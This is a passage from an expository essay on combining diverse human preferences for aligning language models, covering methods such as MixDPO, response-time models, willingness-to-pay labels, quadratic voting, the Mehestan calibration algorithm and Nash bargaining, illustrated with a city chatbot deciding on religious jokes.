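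Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, built from the survey answers of real Americans. A language model estimated how likely each was to prefer one reply to another. Standard training disagreed with the simulated population's average preference on about 12 percent of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8 percent. The simulated people didn't meet the symmetry condition exactly, so the method can help even when the condition fails. But it doesn't help in the example where 60 percent prefer A by 2 points and 40 percent prefer B by 5, because A still wins 53 percent of comparisons and the sign estimator also ranks it first. The method also keeps their model's assumption that everyone's preferences share a common unit. The test calculated the "true" utilities from the simulated people's choice probabilities, so it too treated more consistent choices as stronger preferences.

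*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed β in direct preference optimization with a distribution of β values learned from the data. On PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people with diverse values, the better of the method's two versions raised a small model's win rate against a baseline from 51 to 62 percent. On a dataset with less varied preferences, that version lowered the win rate from 69 to 58 percent, while the other raised it slightly.

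MixDPO lets people differ in how sharply they respond to quality but, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge, assumes that they all have the same idea of quality. Every value of β is positive, so none can turn a preference for A into a preference for B. This means the method can't represent opposed preferences and so doesn't compare them. With only two replies, the one that wins most comparisons always ranks higher, just as in standard training. Training also doesn't learn which annotators have a high β.

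Another approach is to ask each person the same question several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. The obvious estimate of a person's preference, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, is infinite if they pick the same reply every time. One of the paper's methods instead uses a sum for the wins minus a sum for the losses. For someone who picks A in four of five tries, the estimate is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) − 1, or about 1.08 points.

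In the 60–40 example, this method still puts A ahead on average with five repetitions, but puts B ahead with ten. The method requires each person's answers to be independent, but someone who remembers their last answer will probably repeat it, which makes a mild preference look strong. Even three answers per person may be hard to get, since an early Chatbot Arena dataset averaged fewer than three votes per user (240,000 votes from 90,000 users). Aiyer and Shao also keep utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that β is known and the same for everyone.

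*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that one answer per person is enough if we also know how long it took. It uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence fluctuates at random but drifts toward the preferred option, faster if the preference is stronger. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold. If we ignore the times, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, and choices reveal only the threshold multiplied by the drift. The times let us separate the two. In the 60–40 example, B's supporters would usually answer faster, which shows that they care more even though both groups nearly always pick their favorite. With enough data, the distortion falls to 1.

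Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. It scored 0.998 on a measure where 1 means a perfect match with the participants' average preferences, while standard fitting scored about 0.993. AI developers' preference datasets don't usually include response times, though recording them would take little effort.

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which Echenique and colleagues say amounts to assuming the same β. In their model, if someone with a drift and threshold of 1 becomes more careful and doubles the threshold, they take about two and a half times as long to decide, although their preference is no weaker. Someone who still assumed the original threshold would wrongly infer a weaker preference from the slower answers.

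*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison explicit. It starts with a separate set of preferences for each person, on the Bradley-Terry scale, and adds them up with weights that a planner chooses. Separate estimates avoid the squeezing, so in the 60–40 example equal weights put B first. Equal weights would still count Bob's taste for short replies eleven times as much as Ann's concern about her daughter's treatment, but the planner could change the weights. People who know that stronger preferences count for more have a reason to exaggerate. One of the paper's solutions is to keep only which option each person prefers on each question, which removes that incentive but also discards how strong each preference is.

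## Asking people how strongly they care, and what they gain by exaggerating

Developers could ask people how strongly they care, for instance as a rating or a price. But the answers don't share a common unit either, and anyone who knows the answers will affect a decision has a reason to exaggerate.

### The same scale without the same unit

People who evaluate text generators usually average the ratings from their annotators and rank the systems by those averages. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, point out that giving everyone the same scale doesn't make their numbers comparable. On a scale from 0 to 100, one annotator may give scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. If both rate the same replies, the difference in level cancels out because it shifts every system's average by the same amount. If they rate different replies, the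 system rated by the more generous annotator looks better. A difference in spread matters in both cases. Someone who uses the whole scale has ten times as much influence as someone who stays between 45 and 55, even if they care equally.

Short rating scales can also rank systems wrongly because annotators have to round. Suppose an annotator's utilities run from 0 to 5 and they round up to get a rating from 1 to 5. A system whose replies are all worth 2.1 gets a 3 every time. Another system's replies are worth 2 half the time and 3 the other half, so its average rating is 2.5. The second system's replies are worth more on average (2.5 versus 2.1), but it gets the lower average rating (2.5 versus 3).

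Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite Craig Boutilier's 2003 proof that averaging is legitimate when everyone agrees which outcomes are best and worst and uses the same two numbers for them. Translators can come close to this if developers show them one correct translation and one useless one. The city's residents can't, because the supporters' favorite chatbot policy is the one the objectors like least. The condition also assumes that the distance from worst to best counts equally for everyone, as the zero-one rule does.

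Developers often standardize ratings instead, which amounts to variance normalization. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that this may fail because ratings needn't be normally distributed. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe a more basic difficulty in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Suppose one participant scores two replies 70 and 75, another scores them 5 and 20, and both rate this way in all their conversations. The second person may just be a harsher rater, in which case standardizing is right. But they may also come from a community that all the models serve badly, and standardizing would then erase their complaint. Kirk and colleagues conclude that their data can't separate the two explanations.

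*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examines ratings based on the errors that experts find in a text, where harsh raters can dominate the average. If experts rarely report false errors but differ in how many real ones they catch, a harsh rater may also be more observant.

PRISM contains a little evidence on how people use the slider, because some participants rated the same reply to the same prompt. In 40 such cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When one person rated identical replies more than once, the average gap was only 5.8 points, so carelessness doesn't explain most of the difference between people. Eight participants gave the greeting "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores between 21 and 100. Much of that spread probably comes from how they used the slider, since a greeting is unlikely to have pleased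 some of them that much more than others. A model's "yes" to the question of whether God exists got scores of 71, 17 and 17, which may well reflect real disagreement.

Some individuals are less consistent than that average suggests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave identical replies from the same model scores that were 15 to 90 points apart. It only counted gaps of at least 15 points, so we can't infer from the number how common such lapses are.

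Kirk and colleagues got the same ranking of the models from raw and standardized scores. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to rank models by average appeal, but less so for the city, where the result depends on how much weight 30 objectors get against 70 supporters.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose asking annotators how much they would pay to get the better of two replies, which at least measures preferences in a unit everyone knows. Their argument starts from a weakness of the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the replies in one pair differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. People will choose the better reply nearly 100 percent of the time in both pairs, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large.

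They also prove that no method can solve this problem using only choices between replies. For example, two chatbots might differ on two prompts, with the first better on a medical prompt and the second better on a prompt about style. A developer who cares mostly about medicine and one who cares mostly about style would make the same choice on each prompt, producing identical data. Any method must therefore pick the same chatbot for both developers, and it will be the wrong chatbot for one of them.

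To collect the missing information, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, who gave more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of replies. For each pair, the labeler picked the better reply and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. The labelers reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than just picking a reply. One of the highest amounts was for a full answer to a question about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. One of the lowest was for a more formal definition of "nuclear family".

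Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On new examples, the first model's error in predicting the amounts was 56 percent lower. This comparison favors the first model, since only that one was trained on amounts, but it shows that the amounts weren't just noise.

Whitfill and Slocum ran another, more convincing experiment, in which labelers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to decide which model they preferred overall. Training on a labeler's stated amounts favored the model that labeler preferred in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on choices. In a larger test, the two methods performed about equally, with training on amounts producing the preferred reply in 52 percent of cases and training on choices in 51 percent. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the cases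 by the stated amounts, those figures rose to 57 and 53 percent. Training on amounts did worse on matters of style, as one would expect if it gave priority to more important improvements.

All of this is good evidence that people can report how much one improvement matters to them compared with another, but not that we can tell whether one person cares more than another. Whitfill and Slocum use labelers to stand in for the developer. They say they want to optimize only the developer's preference, and so don't have to combine preferences across people.

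This explains why they divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, a form of variance normalization. They justify it on the grounds that multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. Suppose Ann would pay $1, $2 and $9 for three improvements, and Bob would pay $10, $20 and $90. After the division, their numbers are the same. If both are estimating what the same developer wants, Bob probably thinks in larger sums, and the division corrects for that. But if Ann and Bob are residents with preferences of their own, the division removes the common unit, which was the main reason to use money.

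Keeping the amounts in dollars would favor richer people, because they can pay more. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much money they have. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that utility is hard to infer from willingness to pay, especially when wealth is unequal. Suppose each of the 70 supporters would pay $5 to have religious jokes and each of the 30 objectors would pay $10 to avoid them. The supporters' total is $350 and the objectors' is $300, so the jokes stay. But if the supporters earn three times as much as the objectors, and a dollar is therefore worth a third as much to them, the objectors' $300 is worth as much as $900 from the supporters. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the advantage of the rich, but it would also remove any real difference in how strongly people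 care.

The amounts in the dataset are also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research showing that people give broadly similar answers whether or not they have to pay. Their labelers earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another, and had no personal stake in the result. A resident who wants to keep religious jokes out of the city's chatbot does have a stake and could write $10,000 as easily as $10.

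### Why honest ratings lose

Putting everyone's numbers on a fixed scale removes the benefit of writing an inflated figure like $10,000. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives this as one reason for normalizing. But people can still misreport how much more they value one option than another within that scale.

Suppose the city asks residents to score the three chatbot policies from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores. If everyone is honest, "gentle jokes" beats "any jokes" by 77.5 to 70, as it did under range normalization. But a supporter of "any jokes" who expects a close contest between the two has a reason to lower their honest score of 0.75 for "gentle jokes" to 0. If 11 supporters do this, the total for "gentle jokes" drops to 69.25 and "any jokes" wins.

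In a large vote, each extra tenth of a point changes a policy's chances by about the same amount. If raising a policy's score from 0 to 0.75 makes a good result more likely, raising it to 1 helps even more, and if raising the score makes a good result less likely, the best score is 0. A strategic voter therefore has no reason to give a score between 0 and 1, so their ballot doesn't show how strongly they care.

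When some voters exaggerate their scores, those who answer honestly have less influence. *range voting harmful* (2024), a blog post by someone who has seen range voting used in polarized committees, makes this complaint. Strategic scoring is allowed, but only some people do it, so the result depends partly on how people understand the ballot.

Variance normalization seems to remove the reward for extreme scores, because pushing scores apart also raises the standard deviation that the rule divides them by. It does make honesty the best policy if every pair of options is equally likely to be in a close contest. A resident's expected benefit then depends on how closely the pattern of gaps on their ballot matches their real gaps. Because the rule fixes the overall spread, residents do best by reporting the true pattern.

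The assumption fails if residents know which options can win. Suppose the supporters know a ban can't win. They no longer need to use any of their spread to oppose it, so they can put "any jokes" at the top, "gentle jokes" at the bottom and the ban exactly in the middle.

| | Honest gap between any jokes and gentle jokes | Largest possible gap | Supporters needed to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
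| Range normalization | 0.25 | 1 | 11 |
| Variance normalization | 0.59 | 2.45 | 9 |

Variance normalization is slightly easier to manipulate in this case. It prevents people from gaining by multiplying all their numbers, but they can still gain by moving influence to the contests that matter. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible about these two policies, both rules give the same result as a majority vote, and the "any jokes" policy wins by 70 to 30.

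### A price that rises with each vote

Quadratic voting makes people pay for influence. In Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl's original version, casting x votes costs x² dollars, multiplied by some constant, and the organizers divide each person's payment equally among the other voters. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who casts 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third, which costs 16 + 9 + 1 = 26.

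The quadratic price is meant to make people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If the result is worth u dollars to someone, and an extra vote has a chance p of changing it, then each vote is worth p·u dollars to them. When x votes cost x² dollars, the next vote costs about 2x, so they stop buying when 2x equals p·u. Someone with five times as much at stake buys five times as many votes and pays 25 times as much. With a flat price per vote, people would buy either none or as many as they could afford. Lalley and Weyl proved that if everyone agrees on p, only the quadratic price leads to the result with the highest total utility. That total is measured in dollars, so the objection about wealth still applies.

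Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos suggested giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across several votes. Credits have no use outside these votes, so how a person spends them shows how much they care about one question compared with the others. Suppose each resident has 100 credits for the city's ten yes-or-no questions, and the objectors again care five times as much about religious jokes as about each of the other nine.

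| | Votes on jokes, each person | Votes on each other question, each person | Total on jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 supporters | 3.2 | 3.2 | 221 |
| 30 objectors | 8.6 | 1.7 | 257 |

The objectors win on the jokes and have little influence on everything else. Broad variance normalization gave the same result, because a budget that limits the sum of squared votes fixes a person's total spread. The budget also has the same weakness, since supporters who notice that the other nine questions are safe can each put all 100 credits into the jokes and cast 10 votes. Six supporters doing this are enough to reverse the result. If the city held only one yes-or-no vote, everyone would spend their whole budget on it, as the competing theories did under Nash voting in the trolley experiments, and how strongly they cared would make no difference.

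Georgescu and colleagues extend the fixed budget to a single vote with more than two options. They find that people can express how strongly they care, and that a majority's favorite can lose. They also find that the choice between two options doesn't depend on a third, but their definition assumes that when the third option appears, people change only their votes on that option. Someone who has already spent their whole budget can't vote on the new option without taking credits away from the others.

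They consider collusion the most worrying weakness. One person needs 36 credits to cast 6 votes, but three people casting 2 votes each need only 12 credits in total. Groups that can coordinate, such as a congregation or an online forum, therefore get more votes for their credits than people who act alone. Voters can also gain by rating another option above their real favorite.

### Strategic annotators

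Annotators whose answers train a reward model are in a similar position. An and Du argue that annotators answer strategically once they understand how developers combine their answers, and suggest rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, a single annotator can leave the group with a policy that has almost no value to it, even though a very good one was available. In the paper's example, this annotator strongly disagrees with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

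A strategyproof method, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, would prevent this. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any such method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable total. Their proof relies on a voting theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that a strategyproof method has to either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. Following one annotator works badly when everyone else wants something different, and two fixed options may both be nearly worthless.

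Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an approximately strategyproof method that estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of a reply, then takes the median weight for each feature. An annotator who already dislikes religious jokes can't lower the median by claiming to dislike them a hundred times as much, but neither can one who really does. The majority therefore gets its way however much the minority stands to lose, as under the median rule for moral theories. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method approaches the best total as the number of annotators and judgments grows. This can hold only where the median is close to the average, which it isn't when a minority cares far more than the majority.

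### Actions that cost something

Fickinger and colleagues try to get honest information about people's preferences from what they do instead of what they say. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose goals it has to learn, often by watching them act. A multi-principal assistance game has several people with different goals. In the researchers' version, each person first does some work, and the robot then uses what it saw to try to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards.

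People can exaggerate through actions too. Suppose a robot will divide its time between cleaning and gardening by averaging how two people divide theirs. Bob spends 20 percent of his time cleaning, and Ann wants the robot to spend 50 percent. If she spends half her time cleaning, the average will be only 35 percent, but she can raise it to 50 by spending 80 percent. Fickinger and colleagues show that for a common family of learning methods, a computer can work out such misleading behavior quickly, so nobody can count on manipulation being too difficult. They compare this with Tay, a Twitter chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments by sending it extreme messages.

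Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Ann's total reward is β times the reward from her own work, plus the reward from the robot's work. Suppose both rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. If Ann takes anything other than the best action for her own work, she loses at least β. The most she can gain by misleading the robot is M. If β is greater than M, she does best to be honest, whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where racist messages have consequences for the sender.

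Smaller losses also discourage exaggeration. In one calculation for a vote with three people and three options, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to vote strategically. The share falls to a ninth if people benefit as much from their own action as from the group's.

But honest behavior may still reveal only a person's favorite. Suppose Ann's utilities for three options are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would choose it for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues therefore suggest that the robot reward each person only the first time they choose a given option, so that each person works down their own list. This gives the robot everyone's ranking, but not the size of the gaps between options. An earlier version of the work, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), assumes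 that each person's utilities add up to 1, so the comparison between people depends on a normalization even when they have every reason to be honest.

We also have to be able to compare what people give up before we can use it to tell who cares more. Time is more evenly distributed than money, but it isn't equally valuable to everyone. Suppose Ann waits two hours to speak against the jokes at a public meeting, and Bob waits ten minutes to speak for them. If Ann is retired and Bob has children to pick up from school, his ten minutes may have been the greater sacrifice, even though her longer wait makes her seem to care more.

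### Inferring strength without asking

Developers could also try to infer how strongly residents care from what they do anyway, such as how often they close the chatbot after a joke about religion. Residents who close it lose the rest of the answer, and those who don't know that the system counts such actions have no reason to pretend.

This protection weakens once people find out how developers measure the strength of their preferences. An and Du compare this to content moderation, where users rewrite their posts to get past a filter and so change the data it has to handle. Objectors could close the chatbot after every joke, even ones that don't bother them. If developers inferred strength from response times, people could answer quickly on purpose.

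How much this matters depends on how much a person personally loses by exaggerating, compared with the influence they could gain. Fickinger and colleagues' guarantee requires a large loss because it covers the case where one person can change everything the robot does. In a city of a million, a single resident has so little influence that even a small inconvenience may be enough to keep them honest. An organized group has more influence, and its members may not mind the inconvenience, as the pranksters who trained Tay evidently didn't.

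Even when people aren't trying to exaggerate, their behavior doesn't measure how strongly they care on a common scale. One resident may close the chatbot because the joke hurt, while another is equally hurt but keeps reading because they need the answer. To conclude that the first cares more, the developers would have to assume that the answer was worth the same to both.

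## Calibrating people against one another on shared items

A chatbot can write millions of different replies, but each resident will judge only a few. This sparsity causes problems for any rule that rescales each person's scores separately. Suppose the true quality of replies runs from 0 to 100, and Carol sees only three, worth 90, 92 and 95. Range normalization turns her scores into 0, 0.4 and 1. The reply worth 90 now gets the same score from Carol as a worthless reply gets from someone who saw the whole range, and her 5-point difference counts as much as that person's 100-point difference.

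In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) point out that we can't expect chance to even this out. In peer review, papers tend to go to people who know the subject, and some reviewers prefer to review only the best work. By contrast, Wang and Shah's method for raters with unknown scales required items to be assigned to raters at random.

### Two voters and four items

Their example has four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the voters are like Ann, who judges the first three items and reports the true scores minus 1. The other half are like Bob, who judges the last three, doubles the true scores and adds 2.

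| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's report | −3 | −2 | 0 | |
| Bob's report | | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Ann, rescaled to 0–1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | |
| Bob, rescaled to 0–1 | | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Average of the rescaled scores | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 |
| True scores, rescaled to 0–1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Rescaling gives Ann and Bob the same unit only because the items each of them saw happen to span 3 true points. Both now put items 2 and 3 two-thirds of a point apart. But Ann's zero is item 1 and Bob's is item 2, so averaging their scores makes the gap between items 2 and 3 four times as large as the gap between items 1 and 2, when it should be twice as large. Adding more voters like Ann and Bob wouldn't correct this error.

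Those averages still put the items in the right order, but rescaling can also lose the order. Suppose items are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and every voter judges the first two items and one other. If the other item is worth 3, the voter's rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. If it is worth 1,000, they are 0, about 0.001 and 1. Every item from the third onward therefore scores 1, so these items all tie. Allouah and colleagues use this case to prove that any reasonable rule that rescales each person's scores separately, and then combines them item by item, can fail to recover preferences that everyone shares. The proof covers both range and variance normalization.

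But we can correct this using the voters' own answers. Everyone judged items 1 and 2, and the gap between their scores is 0.5 for one voter and 0.001 for another. If we multiply the second voter's scores by about 500, the gaps match, and item 1,000 ends up far above item 3.

### How Mehestan finds a common scale

Allouah and colleagues call their algorithm Mehestan, after an early Asian forerunner of parliaments. It has four steps.

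1. Rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the items that person judged.
2. Find a scaling factor for each person. Take two people, n and m, who both gave different scores to the same two items, and divide the size of m's gap by the size of n's. Average this ratio over all such pairs of items, then over everyone who can be compared with n, including n (whose own ratio is 1). Multiply n's scores by the result.
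3. Find a shift for each person. Work out how much higher or lower other people's scaled scores are, on average, for the items they share with n, and move n's scores by the average of those differences.
4. Combine everyone's adjusted scores for each item.

Ann and Bob already have the same unit, so their factors are both 1. Ann's scores are a third of a point higher on both items they share. If there are as many voters like Ann as like Bob, Ann's scores move down by a sixth and Bob's move up by a sixth. They then agree on items 2 and 3, and the four items score −0.17, 0.17, 0.83 and 1.17. The gaps between successive items are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 1, the same as the true gaps.

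The second step matters more if Carol judges only items 3 and 4, and Dan judges all four. After the first step, Carol's small difference between items 3 and 4 fills the whole scale, so her gap is 1, while Dan's is 0.25. Carol's factor is the average of 0.25 and 1, or 0.625, and Dan's is the average of 4 and 1, or 2.5. Multiplying by these factors makes the gap 0.625 for both.

### Limiting what one voter can do

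When other people's answers help to set Ann's scale, a dishonest voter can distort it. If Ann sees a large difference between two replies, the dishonest voter can give them almost the same score. The ratio of that voter's score gap to hers is then close to 0, which shrinks her scale and makes her seem almost indifferent.

Mehestan therefore limits each person's effect at every step. In the last step, it replaces the ordinary median with a *quadratically regularized median*, the number z that minimizes

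z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + … + |z − xₖ|,

where x₁ to xₖ are the scores an item received. Without the first term, z would be the ordinary median. The first term pulls z toward 0, and each voter can pull it away with only limited force. Suppose a single voter has judged a reply and gives it a million points. The median is a million, but with L at 0.1 the regularized median is 0.1, just as it would be if the voter had given 1 point. It takes ten voters who all give 1 point to raise the result to 1.

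The second and third steps use a related average that pulls extreme values toward the center. The more voters there are, the further a value can be from the center before the average pulls it in, so with enough voters the result is the ordinary average.

Allouah and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first, *Lipschitz resilience*, is that removing any one voter changes an item's final score by at most L (each step gets an allowance of L/7, so that the effects can't add up to more). The second, *sparse unanimity*, applies when all voters have the same preferences and differ only in the unit and zero point they use. If every two voters gave different scores to at least one pair of items they both judged, and more than N₀ voters judged each item, Mehestan recovers the shared preferences exactly, up to an arbitrary unit and zero point. The number needed is

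N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²,

where the gaps are the differences between the true scores of items that aren't equally good.

In the four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so N₀ is 128/L. With L at 0.1, each item needs more than 1,280 voters. If we reduce L to 0.01 for better protection against attackers, each item needs more than 12,800. Allouah and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off.

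### A test with simulated voters

They also tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 items. The true scores were the same for all voters, but each voter multiplied them by a random positive number, shifted them by another, and judged only a small random share of the items. To bias the missing data, half of the voters never judged the best 20 percent of items and the other half never judged the worst 20 percent.

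With enough judgments per voter, Mehestan's results correlated closely with the true scores. Taking the median after 0–1 scaling did worse, and taking the median of the raw scores did worse still. Mehestan did much better than the guarantee implies. With 300 items drawn at random, the two closest are usually so close together that the formula requires more than a trillion voters per item.

But plain 0–1 scaling beat Mehestan when voters judged very few items. If each voter judges only 2 percent of the items open to them, most voters don't share even two items with anyone else, so there is little to calibrate them against. A city using this method would have to make sure residents' judgments overlap, for instance by showing everyone some of the same replies.

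Mehestan's advantage was clearest when a few items were far better or worse than the rest. These outliers set the endpoints of the 0–1 scale and squeeze all the other scores together.

Another test added malicious voters, who all submitted the same random scores. They judged every item, while honest voters judged about 8 percent of them, so malicious scores outnumbered honest ones on a typical item once about 8 percent of the voters were malicious. Mehestan stayed much more accurate with L at 0.1 than with no limit on each voter's effect, and the limit reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest.

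The simulation shows that Mehestan can correct for different uses of a scale. It doesn't test what happens when people want different things, because the honest voters in all these tests agreed completely.

### Mehestan at Tournesol

Tournesol is a platform where volunteers compare online videos to help decide which ones to recommend. *Tournesol* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes its goal as building a large, secure database of reliable human judgments. Two of Mehestan's four inventors, Lê-Nguyên Hoang and Oscar Villemaud, have worked with the association that runs the platform.

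The platform's software first turns each user's comparisons into scores with a generalized version of the Bradley-Terry model. According to Tournesol's *Pipeline*, the software's documentation, the default settings then use Mehestan to put users on a common scale, with L set to 0.1 and at most 100 "scalers", the users against whom the software calibrates everyone else. This limit saves a lot of computing, because the work of comparing every pair of users on every pair of videos grows quickly.

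The last step defaults to a regularized 20th percentile, the value that a fifth of users' scores fall below, whereas the published algorithm uses a regularized median. A video that most users like can therefore get a low score if more than a fifth of users dislike it.

Comparisons can also provide shared gaps where ratings don't. If people give the top rating to everything they like, Mehestan has no gap between those items to use. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) combine ratings and comparisons by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item on the border between good and bad. They find that, for a fixed budget, collecting both can work better than collecting either alone when the order of the best items matters most and the comparisons concentrate on those items. But their model estimates a single set of scores, so it doesn't address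 how to weigh one person's concern against another's.

### When people really do care more

Suppose we had a true common unit for the city's residents and could see how much they value three replies.

| | Each of 70 supporters | Each of 30 objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate reply, no joke | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate reply, no joke | 10 | 10 |
| Accurate reply with a religious joke | 20 | −15 |

Everyone cares equally about accuracy. Adding the joke to an accurate reply raises the supporters' total by 700 points and lowers the objectors' by 750, so leaving it out is slightly better.

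If we calibrated residents only on the two replies without jokes, an objector's loss would correctly stay at 2.5 times a supporter's gain. But Mehestan uses every pair of items that two people have both judged, including pairs they disagree about, and counts only the size of each gap, not its direction. If all the residents judge all three replies, the average ratio is 1.14 for an objector compared with a supporter, and 1.13 for a supporter compared with an objector. If the two ratios were consistent, each would be the reciprocal of the other. Instead, each group's scores seem to need stretching to match the other's, a sign that the method's central assumption has failed.

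After scaling, an objector's loss is only 2.1 times a supporter's gain. The scaled gains add up to 36.4 and the scaled losses to 32.9, so the joke wins under a sum. Mehestan takes a median instead of a sum, and with enough voters the choice of percentile matters more than the calibration.

| | Accurate reply, no joke | Accurate reply with joke |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the calibrated scores | 0.54 | 1.06 |
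| 20th percentile of the calibrated scores | 0.54 | −0.05 |

The median gives the joke the supporters' score because they are a majority. The 20th percentile gives it the objectors' score because they make up more than a fifth of the residents.

Neither guarantee helps much with a disagreement this large. Allouah and colleagues suspect that no algorithm with Lipschitz resilience can recover preferences that only a majority shares. Resilience limits how far a few dissenters can move a score, but with L at 0.1, the 384 objectors in a city of 1,280 voters could move it by up to 38.4 points, far more than the whole range of scores in the table.

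Calibration also can't detect that someone cares more about everything. If each objector really cared twice as much about both accuracy and jokes, all their numbers would double, and leaving out the joke would be better by 1,500 to 700. But the first step, range normalization, cancels the doubling, as if the objectors were just in the habit of using bigger numbers. Shared items wouldn't let PRISM's researchers tell harsh raters from badly served ones either, because the same reply can serve one person better than another.

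In peer review, this is harmless because reviewers are supposed to be estimating the same quality. Calibrating the city's residents requires a further assumption, that they all care equally about the shared items, which is easier to accept for some items than for others. Developers might reasonably assume that residents care roughly equally about getting a correct bus timetable, and use that to measure how much they care about jokes. The result wouldn't depend on each person's best and worst outcomes, so an objector who also cared enormously about life after death would no longer lose influence over the chatbot.

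But the unit then depends on which shared items we choose. Suppose the objectors value accuracy at 5, half as much as the supporters do, and we calibrate on accuracy alone. This doubles the objectors' other numbers relative to the supporters', so they defeat the joke by 150 to 70, although the true totals are still 750 and 700. Objectors who value accuracy as much as the supporters do could get the same result by pretending to value it half as much.

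## Bargaining rules that replace the common unit with a fallback point

Bargaining rules measure each person's gain over a fallback, the outcome people get if they can't agree. They don't use the common unit that scaling and calibration put everyone's numbers into before adding them up. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists bargaining objectives among current approaches to aligning AI systems with people who want different things.

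### Multiplying gains

The best-known rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies everyone's gains over the fallback point and picks the option with the largest product. (Nash learning, a method for training language models, is a different idea.)

| | Gains under X (Ann, Bob) | Gains under Y (Ann, Bob) | Larger sum | Larger product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 9, 1 | 4, 4 | X, 10 to 8 | Y, 16 to 9 |
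| Bob's numbers times 10 | 9, 10 | 4, 40 | Y, 44 to 19 | Y, 160 to 90 |

Changing Bob's unit multiplies every product by the same number, so it can't change the winner. Changing his zero point shifts all his scores, including his fallback score, by the same amount, so his gains stay the same. The comparison therefore depends only on the proportions by which gains change. Going from X to Y multiplies Ann's gain by 4/9 and Bob's by 4, which multiplies the product by 16/9, so Y has the larger product.

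Nash proved that if people can also agree on lotteries, only the product rule has all four properties listed in *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a paper on reward training. The rule doesn't depend on units, treats people symmetrically and never picks an outcome if another would be better for someone and worse for no one. The fourth property is contraction consistency, which means that removing losing options doesn't change the winner. It is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Arrow's requirement of that name. The product rule has it as long as removing an option doesn't also move the fallback, while range and variance normalization both lack it.

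The product can also distinguish between some options that a sum ranks equally. If Ann and Bob are dividing $100 and each values every dollar equally, their range-normalized scores add up to 1 however they divide it. The sum therefore ranks giving everything to Ann the same as an even split, while the product is largest when each gets $50.

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply the rule to moral theories by raising each theory's gain to the power of its credence. They prove that when there are two theories and two options, and each theory's fallback is its worse option, the rule selects a lottery that gives each theory's preferred option a probability equal to that theory's credence. In the city, if the only options were to allow any jokes or to impose a ban, the chatbot would write the jokes 70 percent of the time, no matter how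 strongly either side cared.

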